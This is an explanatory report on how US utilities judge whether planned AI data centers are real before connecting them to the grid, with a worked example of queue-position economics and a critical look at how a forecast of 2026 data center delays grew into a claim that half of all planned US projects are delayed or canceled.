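# How US utilities test whether planned AI data centers are real before connecting them to power

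## What was reported, and how does a data center get connected to the grid?

A data center is a building full of computers, and most in the United States buy their electricity from the local utility. To get power, a developer files an interconnection request, which asks the utility to study a site and connect it to the grid. During the boom in artificial intelligence (AI), utilities have received requests for far more power than data centers are likely to use. Many utilities now want evidence that a project is real before they set power aside for it.

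On 21 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published *How do you know what's real?* (Amir, 2026), which reported that American power companies now require evidence that an AI data center is real before they will connect it, and that 50% of planned buildouts face delay, stalling or cancellation.

The trade press supports the claim about proof. A month earlier, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reported that special tariffs and other measures against speculative projects were taking shape, though public backlash, shifting state policies and the way utilities earn their profits were complicating them. As recently as November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that grids and utilities had no standard practice for vetting such projects.

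The 50% figure is harder to interpret because it combines canceled data centers with delayed ones, which may open just six months late. It is therefore impossible to work out from that figure alone how much of the planned demand will disappear. The headline also does not establish that the utilities' new requirements are holding projects up.

### How much is 300 megawatts?

Utilities size a customer by the most power it will draw at any moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Stargate, the AI campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) equates that with 313,000 median American family homes. At that ratio, a 300 MW data center matches about 78,000 homes.

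A request of that size is now ordinary. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report for a nonprofit association of grid engineers, cites an estimate that more than 650 planned data centers would together add over 176 GW, an average of roughly 270 MW each. A load of 20 or 30 MW once counted as large, according to *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

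"Large load" means a customer big enough to need its own grid study, but the threshold varies. El Paso Electric sets it at 20 MW. Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, applies its process mostly to loads above 50 MW. In Texas the threshold is 75 MW at a single site, according to the *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state.

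### Who decides what

The local utility owns the wires and receives the request. In the early 1900s, the states gave utilities monopolies over defined territories. In return, utilities must get their rates approved and offer service to everyone in their territory, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), written for the Congressional Research Service. That duty makes it awkward for a utility to turn away a customer just because the project looks doubtful.

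Some utilities also own power plants. If one of them agrees to serve 300 MW of demand, it has to secure the generation as well as the power lines. In other regions, competing companies own the plants and sell into a wholesale market, and the utility mainly delivers the power.

The state utility commission approves the prices a utility charges households and businesses, and it usually reviews the utility's plans for new plants. It also conducts prudency reviews, which PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes as judgments on whether an investment was reasonable when the utility made it. A utility that builds for a data center therefore has to consider how the commission will judge the decision years later. Customer-owned cooperatives often take large connections to their own boards.

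In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the wholesale power market and the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. The largest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Southeast and large parts of the West have no regional grid operator, so utilities there plan transmission themselves. Grid operators used to have little contact with new customers. The utility dealt with the developer and told the grid operator when it needed more transmission, which could be late in the process.

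The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States keep authority over sales to final customers, which for decades included even steel mills and refineries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As a result, FERC has had standard procedures for connecting power plants since 2003 but has historically avoided asserting authority over how customers connect. The law firm White & Case says FERC's 2026 orders on customer connections went to only six grid operators. ERCOT is outside FERC's jurisdiction because most of the Texas grid does not exchange power with neighboring states.

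### One request, from inquiry to switch-on

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a new data center campus. The US has no national timetable for connecting it to the grid. Thomas and Matevosyan summarize the process in seven steps, but they found all seven in only a minority of places. The fees and durations below come from individual utilities and regions, and could be quite different for a 300 MW project elsewhere.

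In the inquiry stage, the developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. The utility gives a rough idea of what the local grid can handle and how long a connection might take. Fees generally start later, and the utility has so far committed little more than staff time.

**Application.** The developer then files a formal request with electrical diagrams, technical data and a schedule showing how many megawatts it expects to add each year. Some utilities also ask for land documents. Loads above roughly 20 MW generally connect to the transmission network, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy research nonprofit RMI, so a 300 MW site almost certainly will. Many utilities collect a deposit or study fee at this stage. At CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, intake leads to an engineering analysis that the customer pays for.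 Texas law now sets study fees for the largest loads at $100,000 or more. The project joins the large-load queue, the list of requests awaiting study and connection.

Engineers usually do three studies, each more detailed and expensive than the last. The first, the feasibility study, relies largely on engineering judgment and gives the developer a rough cost and date. The developer can then stop or pay for the next study.

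In the system impact study, engineers add the 300 MW to a computer model of the grid and run it through difficult conditions, such as a summer peak, a winter peak and a spring hour when demand is low. They look for overloaded lines and voltages outside safe limits. They also need to know what happens if the data center suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024, a routine fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed more than 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Engineers paid little attention to this behavior in older load studies. The impact study ends with a list of necessary upgrades and a preliminary division of their cost.

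A facilities study turns that list into engineering designs, with firmer costs and dates. SnoPUD (2026), a public utility in Washington State, charges at least $50,000 for this study, which takes about five to eight months. The applicant then has 30 days to decide whether to proceed. For larger loads, SnoPUD spends another two to three months reviewing the power supply.

That separate review matters because an interconnection study generally covers wires. RMI notes that it does not establish that enough power plants exist to serve the customer. Planners handle that question through the wholesale market or the utility's long-term resource plan. They rely on a projection of future demand, called a load forecast, which a request can inflate well before the developer signs anything binding.

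If the developer goes ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement with the utility. The contract sets out who builds what, who pays, the schedule and the technical rules for the site. The developer must now often post substantial collateral, which is money or a guarantee that the utility can keep if the developer defaults. In turn, the utility must build what it agreed to. At National Grid, which serves part of New York, the customer signs a cost reimbursement agreement and provides a contribution or security, and the utility begins buying equipment with long delivery times.

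The developer typically pays the full cost of the breakers, transformers and short lines that connect its site to the grid, plus a new substation if the site needs one. The extra 300 MW may also overload a line many miles away. Utilities typically spread the cost of reinforcing that line across their customers, on the theory that a stronger network benefits everyone, but some arrangements require the new customer to pay or to lend the money up front.

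During construction, the developer puts up its buildings while the utility designs and builds the grid connection, secures land rights and schedules the outages it needs to work safely. Some developers do part of the electrical construction themselves. National Grid allows two years or more for this stage, including the final switch-on.

**Switch-on.** After the utility has worked on the project for years, engineers test the equipment and energize the site. The data center may then take years to reach 300 MW as the developer fills one hall after another. If network upgrades are running late, some Texas utilities will connect a customer at a lower power limit until the upgrades are complete. National Grid's late-stage tasks also include explaining the first bill to the customer.

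RMI estimates that the whole connection process takes from several months to several years. A site beside a strong substation with spare capacity could be near the short end of that range, but one that needs a new transmission line will take longer.

### Why the utility has to move first

Planners design the US grid for the few hours when demand is highest, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data center that draws 300 MW during those peak hours raises the peak that the grid has to meet. If a study shows that the grid cannot carry the extra demand safely, the data center has to wait for new equipment unless it can cut its use or switch to its own generators during those hours.

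The wait arises because grid infrastructure can take longer to plan and build than a data center. Thomas and Matevosyan estimate that a new data center takes about two to three years to build. At the slow end of their comparison, grid infrastructure takes about seven years to plan and permit and another three to build. If a developer needed such infrastructure and wanted power three years after starting work, the utility would have had to start seven years before the developer did. Few developers know that far ahead what they will build, so the utility works from a forecast, which has to include customers who have not yet committed.

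According to Canary Media, a news site that covers energy, a utility that overbuilds burdens customers with unnecessary costs, while one that underbuilds loses a rare economic opportunity for itself and its community. Kury, an energy policy researcher at the University of Florida, writes in *Data centers need electricity fast* (2025) that regular news of both proposals and cancellations makes it difficult to know how many data centers will be built, and that this uncertainty has a cost.

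### Why a customer's word used to be enough

Utilities have always built ahead of demand, and they used to do it without asking large customers for much proof. Requests were rare and scattered, so a utility could deal with each one individually. Planners were also used to housing developments and factories, and they understood how motors and heating equipment behave on a grid.

Most of the procedures still in use date from that period. Utilities designed them for loads below 50 to 100 MW, and a large system could presumably absorb a mistake of that size. A 300 MW request is three to six times that size, and it often arrives with several others for the same part of the grid.

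Transmission planners also often receive project details late or incomplete, according to an industry survey on large loads by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Opening dates are uncertain, projects grow in phases, and expected demand changes. Engineers may then have to repeat a finished study while other applicants wait.

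## Why do developers request power for data centers they may never build?

Developers often ask for more power than they will use because a place in the large-load queue costs little and could be worth a lot later. In spring 2025, Astrid Atkinson, a former Google software director who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that utilities were "conservatively" receiving five to ten times more requests than there were data centers under construction. According to The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, the incentives in the connection process matter more than deliberate deception.

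### Which requests will not turn into demand

Some requests are duplicates for one real project. In St. John's early 2025 article *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, explains that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a data center it will build only once. If all five plan for it, they will build far more capacity than anyone needs. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie has also described developers who join several queues "hoping one of them will pay off," according to EUCI's *U.S. utilities caught flat-footed*.

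Atkinson said that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google also propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, because they cannot be sure that any one site will get power and permits. That caution is reasonable, since a company with no second site would have to start again if its first proposal failed. Tract, a data center developer, dropped a 30-building proposal near Phoenix in 2024 after local opposition. As a result, even a rich and experienced company may request power for a site where it never builds.

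Land speculators request power for a site before they have a user for it, hoping to sell or lease the land at a higher price once it has a grid connection. Companies and landowners with access to power have rushed to profit from the boom, according to Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). The number of speculators is uncertain. In *Fools Gold* (August 2025), the environmental group Sierra Club used an industry database to identify at least 50 developers that were planning data centers above 50 MW but had few or none in operation. They accounted for nearly a third of the capacity in the database. Sierra Club calls them speculators, but the data doesn't establish that, since a new company may also intend to build.

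Other developers intend to build but lack a tenant, money, or both. The two problems usually go together because a signed customer is critical to financing the building. By late summer 2026, companies had proposed more than 100 data centers in Pennsylvania. An official in the governor's office told Reuters that only 20 had applied for the permits they needed, and that most had secured neither a power source nor a customer. Some of these projects could go ahead quickly if a large technology company signed a lease.

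Finally, a developer can have land, money and a tenant and still ask for too much power or ask for it too soon. It might request 300 MW for a campus that will need 200 MW for its first several years, to avoid joining the queue again when it expands. Utilities know this happens. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, surveyed 25 large utilities in September 2024. About 30% accepted the requested size but assumed the customer would reach it gradually, Utility Dive reported. About another 30% reduced the size based on how mature the project looked, using signs such as land purchases, permits and signed agreements.

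The same survey shows roughly how much utilities discount requests overall. At ten of the utilities, data center requests totaled at least half of the utility's current peak demand. None of the ten expected data center demand to exceed 35% of that peak within five years.

### How a queue position works as an option

A queue position is similar to a financial option, whose holder pays a small amount now for the right to buy something later and decides whether to buy once it knows more. The utility starts studying the site while the developer looks for tenants, permits and better offers elsewhere. If something goes wrong, the developer can usually leave at little cost.

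Developers also file early because position in the queue can determine who gets connected first. A company that waits until it has all its money may end up behind a speculative project that filed two years earlier. Having several open requests also helps developers negotiate. Karl Rábago, a consultant and former Texas utility commissioner, told Utility Dive that data center developers are good at playing utilities off against one another. "You'll buy queue positions all day long," he said, when a position costs less than the chance of using it is worth.

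Rábago's point can be written as a rule. Filing a request pays when:

*chance of success × gain > fee + expected forfeit*

The chance of success is the probability that the developer builds on that site. The gain is what the connection is worth to the developer after all its other costs. The developer pays the fee whatever happens. The expected forfeit is the money it would lose by withdrawing, multiplied by the probability that it withdraws.

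Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW campus and has found five possible sites, each served by a different utility. If it requests 300 MW at each site, the utilities' queues grow by 1,500 MW in total, though the developer will use at most 300 MW. Suppose also that it has a 10% chance of building at each site and a 50% chance of not building at all, and that a connection is worth $50 million. These numbers are illustrative. The table compares a utility that charges a $100,000 fee with one that also requires a $15 million deposit ($50,000 per megawatt) and keeps it if the developer withdraws.

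| For each request | $100,000 fee only | Fee plus $15 million at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (10% of $50 million) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fee | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected forfeit (90% of the money at risk) | $0 | $13.5 million |
| Expected result | $4.9 million profit | $8.6 million loss |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 0.2% | About 23% |

If the fee is the only cost, the developer should file at all five sites. That costs $500,000 in total, against an expected gain of $25 million. A sixth site would be worth adding even if it had only a 1% chance of success.

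With $15 million at risk each time, none of the five requests is worth filing. Since the developer wants only one campus, it would lose at least $60 million by filing all five. A request for a site with a 60% chance of success would still be worth filing, because the expected gain would be $30 million and the expected cost $6.1 million. The basic case for asking developers to put money at risk is that it costs a developer with one strong site much less, on average, than a developer with five sites that are each unlikely to succeed.

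Whether a $15 million deposit deters the developer depends heavily on the gain from a connection, however. If the connection were worth $500 million, a site with a 10% chance of success would have an expected gain of $50 million, and the developer would again file at all five sites. At those odds, the deposit stops deterring the developer once the gain passes $136 million. A technology company that badly needs computing capacity might therefore treat forfeited deposits as a normal cost of keeping its options open. The deposit is also a weaker deterrent if the utility asks for it only after the developer has chosen its site, because the developer can then leave the other four queues without losing any of the $15 million.

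Some evidence suggests that higher costs reduce requests. AEP Ohio, a utility owned by American Electric Power (AEP), adopted a stricter tariff for data centers in 2025. The tariff reduced requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Enverus, an energy research firm, projected that a tariff of this kind could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data center and cut new requests by half, Utility Dive reported.

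Cheap requests probably also lead to more requests. Each one takes up a utility's engineering time and delays the others in the queue. As waits get longer, an early position becomes more valuable, so developers have more reason to file before they are ready and to hold a second place in a queue elsewhere. A developer that waited until it was sure of its project would end up behind those that filed earlier.

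### How big the queues are

Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW of data center requests nationwide in August 2026, according to Techstrong IT. That is about 83% of the capacity of all US utility-scale power plants at the end of 2025. The consultancy expects utilities and grid operators to commit power to about 28% of it, or roughly 300 GW. The total was still above 1,000 GW in October 2026, according to *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII*, which Reuters' marketing studio, Reuters Plus, produced for Wood Mackenzie.

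Wood Mackenzie's national total includes Texas, where ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of requests. If nearly all of those are in the total, roughly 600 GW is elsewhere. In September 2026, Reuters added up the latest figures that ten of the biggest utilities in the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, outside Texas, had given investors, and got about 270 GW.

Utilities are preparing for much less. In March 2026 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, told FERC that utilities were getting ready to connect at least 39 GW of large loads, including factories, according to Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026).

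Individual companies also have far more requests than contracts. AEP, which owns utilities in 11 states, including Texas, had 190 GW of active projects in its queue in November 2025, Latitude Media reported. That was almost seven times the 28 GW it had in large-load contracts through 2030. Southern Company reported 8 GW of contracts at the time and a pipeline of more than 50 GW. By early 2026 that pipeline had passed 75 GW, according to Argus Media. Argus quoted Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research as saying that each request deserves more skepticism as the number of requests grows.

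In October 2026, Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads had risen 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a single 10.4 GW data center project in Ohio. That is three times the figure from a year earlier, although the earlier figure ran only to 2030, so the two may not be comparable. The growth suggests that some requests without a contract are real, but a contract doesn't guarantee that a data center will be built. AEP now has more than twice as much load under contract as its entire system's peak of 37 GW in late 2025.

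Some utilities publish estimates of how much of the queue is real. PSE&G, in New Jersey, had 9.4 GW of potential large loads in mid-2025 and expected only 10% to 20% to connect, according to Energy Central's *PSE&G large load pipeline jumps 47%, to 9.4 GW*. In August 2025, Sierra Club found that NV Energy, in Nevada, assumed 15% of data center customers without firm contracts would come online, while PacifiCorp, a utility in the West, counted none of them.

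PSE&G's range happens to match Atkinson's estimate of five to ten requests per data center. But planners cannot tell from one utility's low success rate how many data centers will go unbuilt nationally, because the totals don't distinguish duplicate requests for one project from requests for separate projects. If the developer in the example above builds its 300 MW campus, only one of its five requests succeeds, a rate of 20%, but all the capacity it wanted gets built. If the five requests had instead come from five land speculators and only one had found a buyer, the rate would also be 20%, but four projects would have gone unbuilt.

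### Why utilities cannot simply compare lists

Neighboring utilities could try to find duplicate requests by comparing their queues for the same developer asking for the same amount of power at about the same time.

The first obstacle is confidentiality. Developers do not want to alert competitors or local opponents, so they buy land and do other early work through companies with vague names. They also use non-disclosure agreements, which bind both utilities and local officials, according to the Sierra Club. A utility that has signed one may not be free to tell a neighboring utility who the customer is. Even if it could share the name on the application, the same developer might have applied to the neighboring utility under a different name.

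Member cooperatives of Great River Energy, a Minnesota power cooperative, and Xcel Energy, a neighboring utility, had received proposals for at least 11 data center campuses around Minneapolis and St. Paul since 2020. By early 2025, only Meta's was under construction. Zachary Ruzycki, who directs resource planning at Great River, told Utility Dive that some of the requests could be duplicates but that there was no good way to tell which.

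Koomey said in early 2025 that there was no national or regional tracking of data center power requests in a form the public could use, and that utilities were not sharing their lists with one another. Researchers at PNNL, a national laboratory in Washington State, say the lack of a standard way to manage queues of large customers requesting power has made the uncertainty worse.

Utilities also differ in which projects they count. Reuters found that some report only projects with signed contracts, while others include inquiries from developers that have committed to nothing. Even "contracted" capacity can include projects at several stages. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, reported 47.1 GW of contracted data center capacity in November 2025. Only 9.8 GW of that was under electric service agreements, which commit the customer to pay for power, Latitude Media reported.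 Another 9 GW was under letters that require customers to reimburse Dominion for its spending if they withdraw.

Published totals also don't show turnover within a queue. In *US utility large-load pipelines*, an analysis for Wood Mackenzie, Hertz-Shargel notes that utilities do not disclose individual projects as they enter and leave. An outsider therefore cannot check whether a 300 MW request disappeared from one queue just as a similar project signed a contract in the next state. Hertz-Shargel also found that at several major utilities, new requests were arriving faster than old ones were advancing or withdrawing. Such a queue grows even if the utility is steadily removing bad projects.

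Utilities have not always wanted to shrink these numbers. In most of the country they earn a regulated profit on what they spend on plants and power lines, so a high forecast can support more investment. In 2024 Microsoft, which builds data centers itself, objected that Southern Company's Georgia Power risked overestimating near-term demand, partly because it was counting projects that had not settled on a location, St. John reported. Large pipelines also appealed to investors, although that may be changing. By November 2026, utility executives had shifted from promoting their data center pipelines to stressing their varied sources of growth and their concern about affordability, according to *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026).

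In February 2025, Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, and Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, proposed a way around the secrecy. Utilities in the same planning region would run standardized queues that show each project's features and status without naming the customer. Similar requests would be easier to spot, but confirming that they were duplicates would probably still require knowing who ultimately owned each project, since a developer's five sites can differ in size and schedule and be filed under five different company names.

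A register of owners could show a utility that a developer had also requested power in four other places, but it would not show which site the developer would pick, because the developer may not know yet.

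## Are half of planned US data centers delayed, stalled or canceled?

To find out which planned data centers are going ahead, someone has to track each one through permits, construction and company statements, a service that research firms sell. One such firm, Sightline Climate, published a forecast in February 2026 that is most likely the source of TechRadar's claim in October that half of planned US data centers are delayed, stalled or canceled. The forecast was much narrower than that claim, covering only data centers due to open in 2026, anywhere in the world. It predicted that 30–50% would not open that year.

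### What Sightline forecast

Wang (2026) set out the forecast in *Data center outlook* on 24 February. Sightline was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. Roughly 140 of these, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW or so had no visible construction, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

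In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed, and the developers of another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice. Given that record, Wang wrote, it would not be surprising if 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 was late too.

Other accounts apply the 26% to projects instead of capacity. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 (about 29) were late and 10% (11) had quietly revised dates. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline also applying the figure to projects. The shares of projects and capacity match only if the late projects were about average in size, so it is unclear how much capacity was late in 2025.

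Sightline's estimate that 30–50% of 2026 capacity will be delayed is also lower than its own construction count implies. If building takes at least 12 months, a site with no work under way in late February cannot open by December, so 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, should miss the year. Sightline's range means that 8 to 11.2 GW opens on time, including at least 3 GW from sites where it had seen no construction. Its analysts may have expected some of those sites to be further along than they looked, or quicker to build than usual.

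Even at the pessimistic end of the range, with half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 late, the 8 GW that opened would be a record for one year. Latitude Media reported that 16 GW was nearly triple what companies had built in 2025, which puts the 2025 total between 5 and 6 GW.

Sightline had counted only nine cancellations when it published the outlook, according to Latitude Media. That number is probably too low, because developers have little reason to announce that a project is over. Hiar reported in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) that Wang thinks a delay is often the clearest public sign that a development is dead. Delays are also hard to see, partly because Amazon and Meta do not share their timelines. QTS, a data center developer, does post the status of its projects online, so Wang could tell that about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW pipeline had missed a deadline at the end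 of 2025 and was still under construction.

### Is 16 GW an American or a global figure?

The 30–50% figure refers to global capacity, according to Sightline Climate's press release (2026). Latitude Media and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also describe the projects as worldwide. Confusion over whether the figure covers only the United States arose in April, when Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about the United States alone.

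The US accounts for about 12 GW, or three-quarters of the global total. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, a summary of the Bloomberg article, reported that about a third of this was under construction, which would be 4 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a rebuttal from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the amount under construction at about 5 GW. Latitude Media described Sightline's global 5 GW as primarily American, so the US part is probably between 4 and 5 GW.

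Some coverage conflated the two totals. *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*, a TechRadar article about American data centers published before the October one, gave planned capacity as "12-16GW".

### How the forecast changed as others repeated it

Bloomberg's article of 1 April 2026 was mainly about the American buildout's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that Bloomberg did not lead with the claim about half of all projects. Other outlets did so within days. Tom's Hardware wrote in the text of its article that close to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or canceled, but its headline presented this as something that had already happened and left out the year.

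In June, Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that the company was becoming Currence, and its estimate began to circulate under the new name. That month Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cited Currence for the fairly careful claim that perhaps half of the projects due in 2026 would not arrive on time. On 27 July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported a "recent" Currence outlook that repeated the February figures: 777 projects, 190 GW announced, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. Readers who remembered the Sightline report could easily have mistaken this for confirmation by a second firm.

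By the end of August, the claim also no longer specified a year. *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026) cited an Economic Times account of Bloomberg's analysis for the claim that up to half of all planned US developments were at risk of delay or cancellation, but its opening summary described the same projects as "now delayed or canceled". On 19 October, *Tech companies need more data centers* (POWER Orlando, 2026), an article by the rigging company ProLift on a radio station's website, asked in its headline why nearly half of all planned projects were delayed or canceled. TechRadar published its claim about 50% of planned buildouts two days later. The broader version of the claim was easy to find by then, and the timing doesn't establish that TechRadar took the number from ProLift.

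Several other estimates happen to be close to one half, which probably made the claim seem better supported than it was. Zou and Taylor wrote in June that roughly half of announced US capacity "will never get built". TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* cited a study by the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, indicating that half of planned data centers would either go unbuilt or take longer than many expect. In *From Pipeline to Powered Land*, Kim of Wood Mackenzie expected fewer than half of announced projects to reach commercial operation.

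These estimates cover the whole pipeline, so they are closer to what TechRadar described than Sightline's February forecast is. They are still predictions about how projects will end, and a project that is on schedule today may be canceled in 2029.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

Knuhtsen and colleagues published their rebuttal on 18 June 2026. They agree that delays and cancellations are happening and describe several in detail, but they argue that the popular figure mostly counts projects that were never going to open in 2026.

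SemiAnalysis, which tracks building work with satellite images, found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. That figure excludes the data centers other developers were building to lease to them. If it is right, Sightline missed a great deal of construction.

The comparison may not be fair, however, because Knuhtsen and colleagues do not specify that all of those sites were due to open in 2026, the only year Sightline's 5 GW covered. According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*, which also drew on Bloomberg's article, Sightline had found another 6.3 GW under construction in the US that was due in 2027. Sightline's total for all sites under construction would therefore also exceed 5 GW.

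Their argument about the sample is stronger. They think Sightline's list is mostly big, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, and that these are the most likely to be delayed. Wang partly agrees, and told Latitude Media that delays seemed most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. Newcomers also account for much of the wider pipeline. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, reported that Aurora Energy Research was tracking 277 GW of planned capacity, 145 GW (52%) of it from companies that had never operated a data center.

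Knuhtsen and colleagues give some examples of what a tracker might count as late:

- A company called Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images showed no physical progress, and there had been no news since the announcement.
- APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026. It was still looking for a developer and a customer at the time.
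- Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 MW of it was ever due in 2026. Some public estimates nevertheless listed the full 1.2 GW for that year.

Cloudburst has since broken ground and won county approval, so the project is real even though its first date was unrealistic. A tracker that counted the full 1.2 GW as late would record 24 times the capacity the company had promised for 2026.

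SemiAnalysis's forecasts barely changed during the six months when the story spread. Its estimate of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its estimate for colocation (data centers that other companies build and lease out) moved by less than 5%.

SemiAnalysis's unchanged forecast doesn't show how many data centers opened on time, since a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong. It also doesn't contradict Sightline's forecast, because SemiAnalysis had put most of the doubtful projects in 2028 or later from the start. When one of those projects fails to open in 2026, Sightline counts it as late, but SemiAnalysis's forecast doesn't change. Half of the capacity announced for 2026 could therefore be late even if nearly all the capacity SemiAnalysis expected that year arrives on schedule.

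Both firms have something to sell. Sightline published its main findings but kept the project-level data for paying clients, which by June included Microsoft and Southern Company. SemiAnalysis repeatedly promotes its paid forecasting model in its article and reserves the last part for subscribers. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the figures behind the 50% claim as the work of careless AI-generated models, but they offer no evidence that Sightline's database was made that way. Sightline says an AI system gathers its data and analysts interpret it. SemiAnalysis uses AI too, with agents that search local filings. An outsider would need both firms' project lists to work out which is closer to the truth.

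### How the percentage depends on the method

The US figures show how much room there is for disagreement. The figures are 12 GW due in 2026, with 5 GW under construction and 7 GW not. Suppose that Sightline overlooked another 5 GW of construction, and that 5 GW of the 7 GW never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. These two assumed amounts are illustrative, as are the 1 GW amounts in the table.

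| What the analyst counts | Late | Total | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything not under construction | 7 GW | 12 GW | 58% |
| The same, plus 1 GW under construction that finishes in January 2027 | 8 GW | 12 GW | 67% |
| Everything not under construction, with the overlooked 5 GW added to the total | 7 GW | 17 GW | 41% |
| The same, without the 5 GW that had unrealistic dates | 2 GW | 12 GW | 17% |
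| Cancellations only, if developers cancel 1 GW | 1 GW | 12 GW | 8% |

The fourth row is roughly how SemiAnalysis sees the market. It gives a much lower share than the first row, but a utility might still care about the first row. If developers of the 5 GW with unrealistic dates had requested power in 2026, someone had to decide whether to plan for it.

Adding later years makes the percentage harder to interpret. Futurism reported that 21.5 GW was due in the US in 2027, of which 6.3 GW was under construction in spring 2026. The other 71% sounds worse than the figure for 2026, but much of it may have been on time, because a data center due in December 2027 that takes 12 to 18 months to build doesn't have to start until some time between June and December 2026.

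The share of data centers counted as delayed also depends on whether an analyst counts projects or megawatts, because large data centers open in stages. DataOne, a developer building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, announced in March 2025 that it would deliver 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that about 25 MW had power in mid-December. By capacity, 75% of the project was late. A count of projects would record one delay, or none if the analyst treats a data center as open once its first servers have power. The first 50 MW building took an estimated 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast for the industry.

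### What later counts found

On 18 October 2026 the Financial Times published a count of actual setbacks, compiled by the regulatory data company RegLayer, which looked only at large projects. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of the article, reports that at least 47 US projects were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval during the year. Four days after the Financial Times article, Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, wrote that the 47 projects had "already fallen through". Some of them were only delayed, so this figure was also being exaggerated as it was repeated.

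As a rough comparison, 47 is about 7% of the 650 or more planned US data centers in the estimate that Thomas and Matevosyan cite. The true share is probably higher, since RegLayer's count is a minimum and leaves out smaller projects, but it would have to be several times higher to reach half. Christian also reported that analysts at Bernstein, an equity research firm, considered only about 35% of planned facilities feasible, but that is a judgment about the future and is weak evidence of how many projects are in trouble now.

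A full count of what opened in 2026 won't be possible until the year is over. An investor commentary on FXStreet (2026) said companies had announced 148 GW of capacity over two and a half years, with 20.6 GW under construction and about 8%, or roughly 12 GW, running. That figure isn't comparable to the 12 GW that Sightline expected in the US in 2026, because the commentary's total spans several years.

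Other evidence suggests that the industry is growing quickly despite the delays. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the power capacity of the largest operating AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest now, xAI's Colossus 2, has about 950 MW for its computers, compared with 237 MW for the largest in August 2024. BloombergNEF now expects the US to have 118 GW of data centers in 2030, 52% more than it forecast in December 2025, according to *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a post on a forum for British investment professionals. BloombergNEF probably would not have raised its forecast by that much if it thought the wider buildout was collapsing.

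### Why projects are late

Difficulty getting power is the most common explanation. Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, Fortune (2026) reported, while US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from a grid connection request to commercial operation. A finished data center may therefore have to wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection. Sightline found no disclosed plan for getting power at about a quarter of the projects due in 2026 and nearly half of all the projects it tracked.

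A project waiting for power may be delayed for reasons other than a utility's doubt that it is real. Latitude Media's summary of Sightline's research lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as the causes of delay, but not vetting by utilities.

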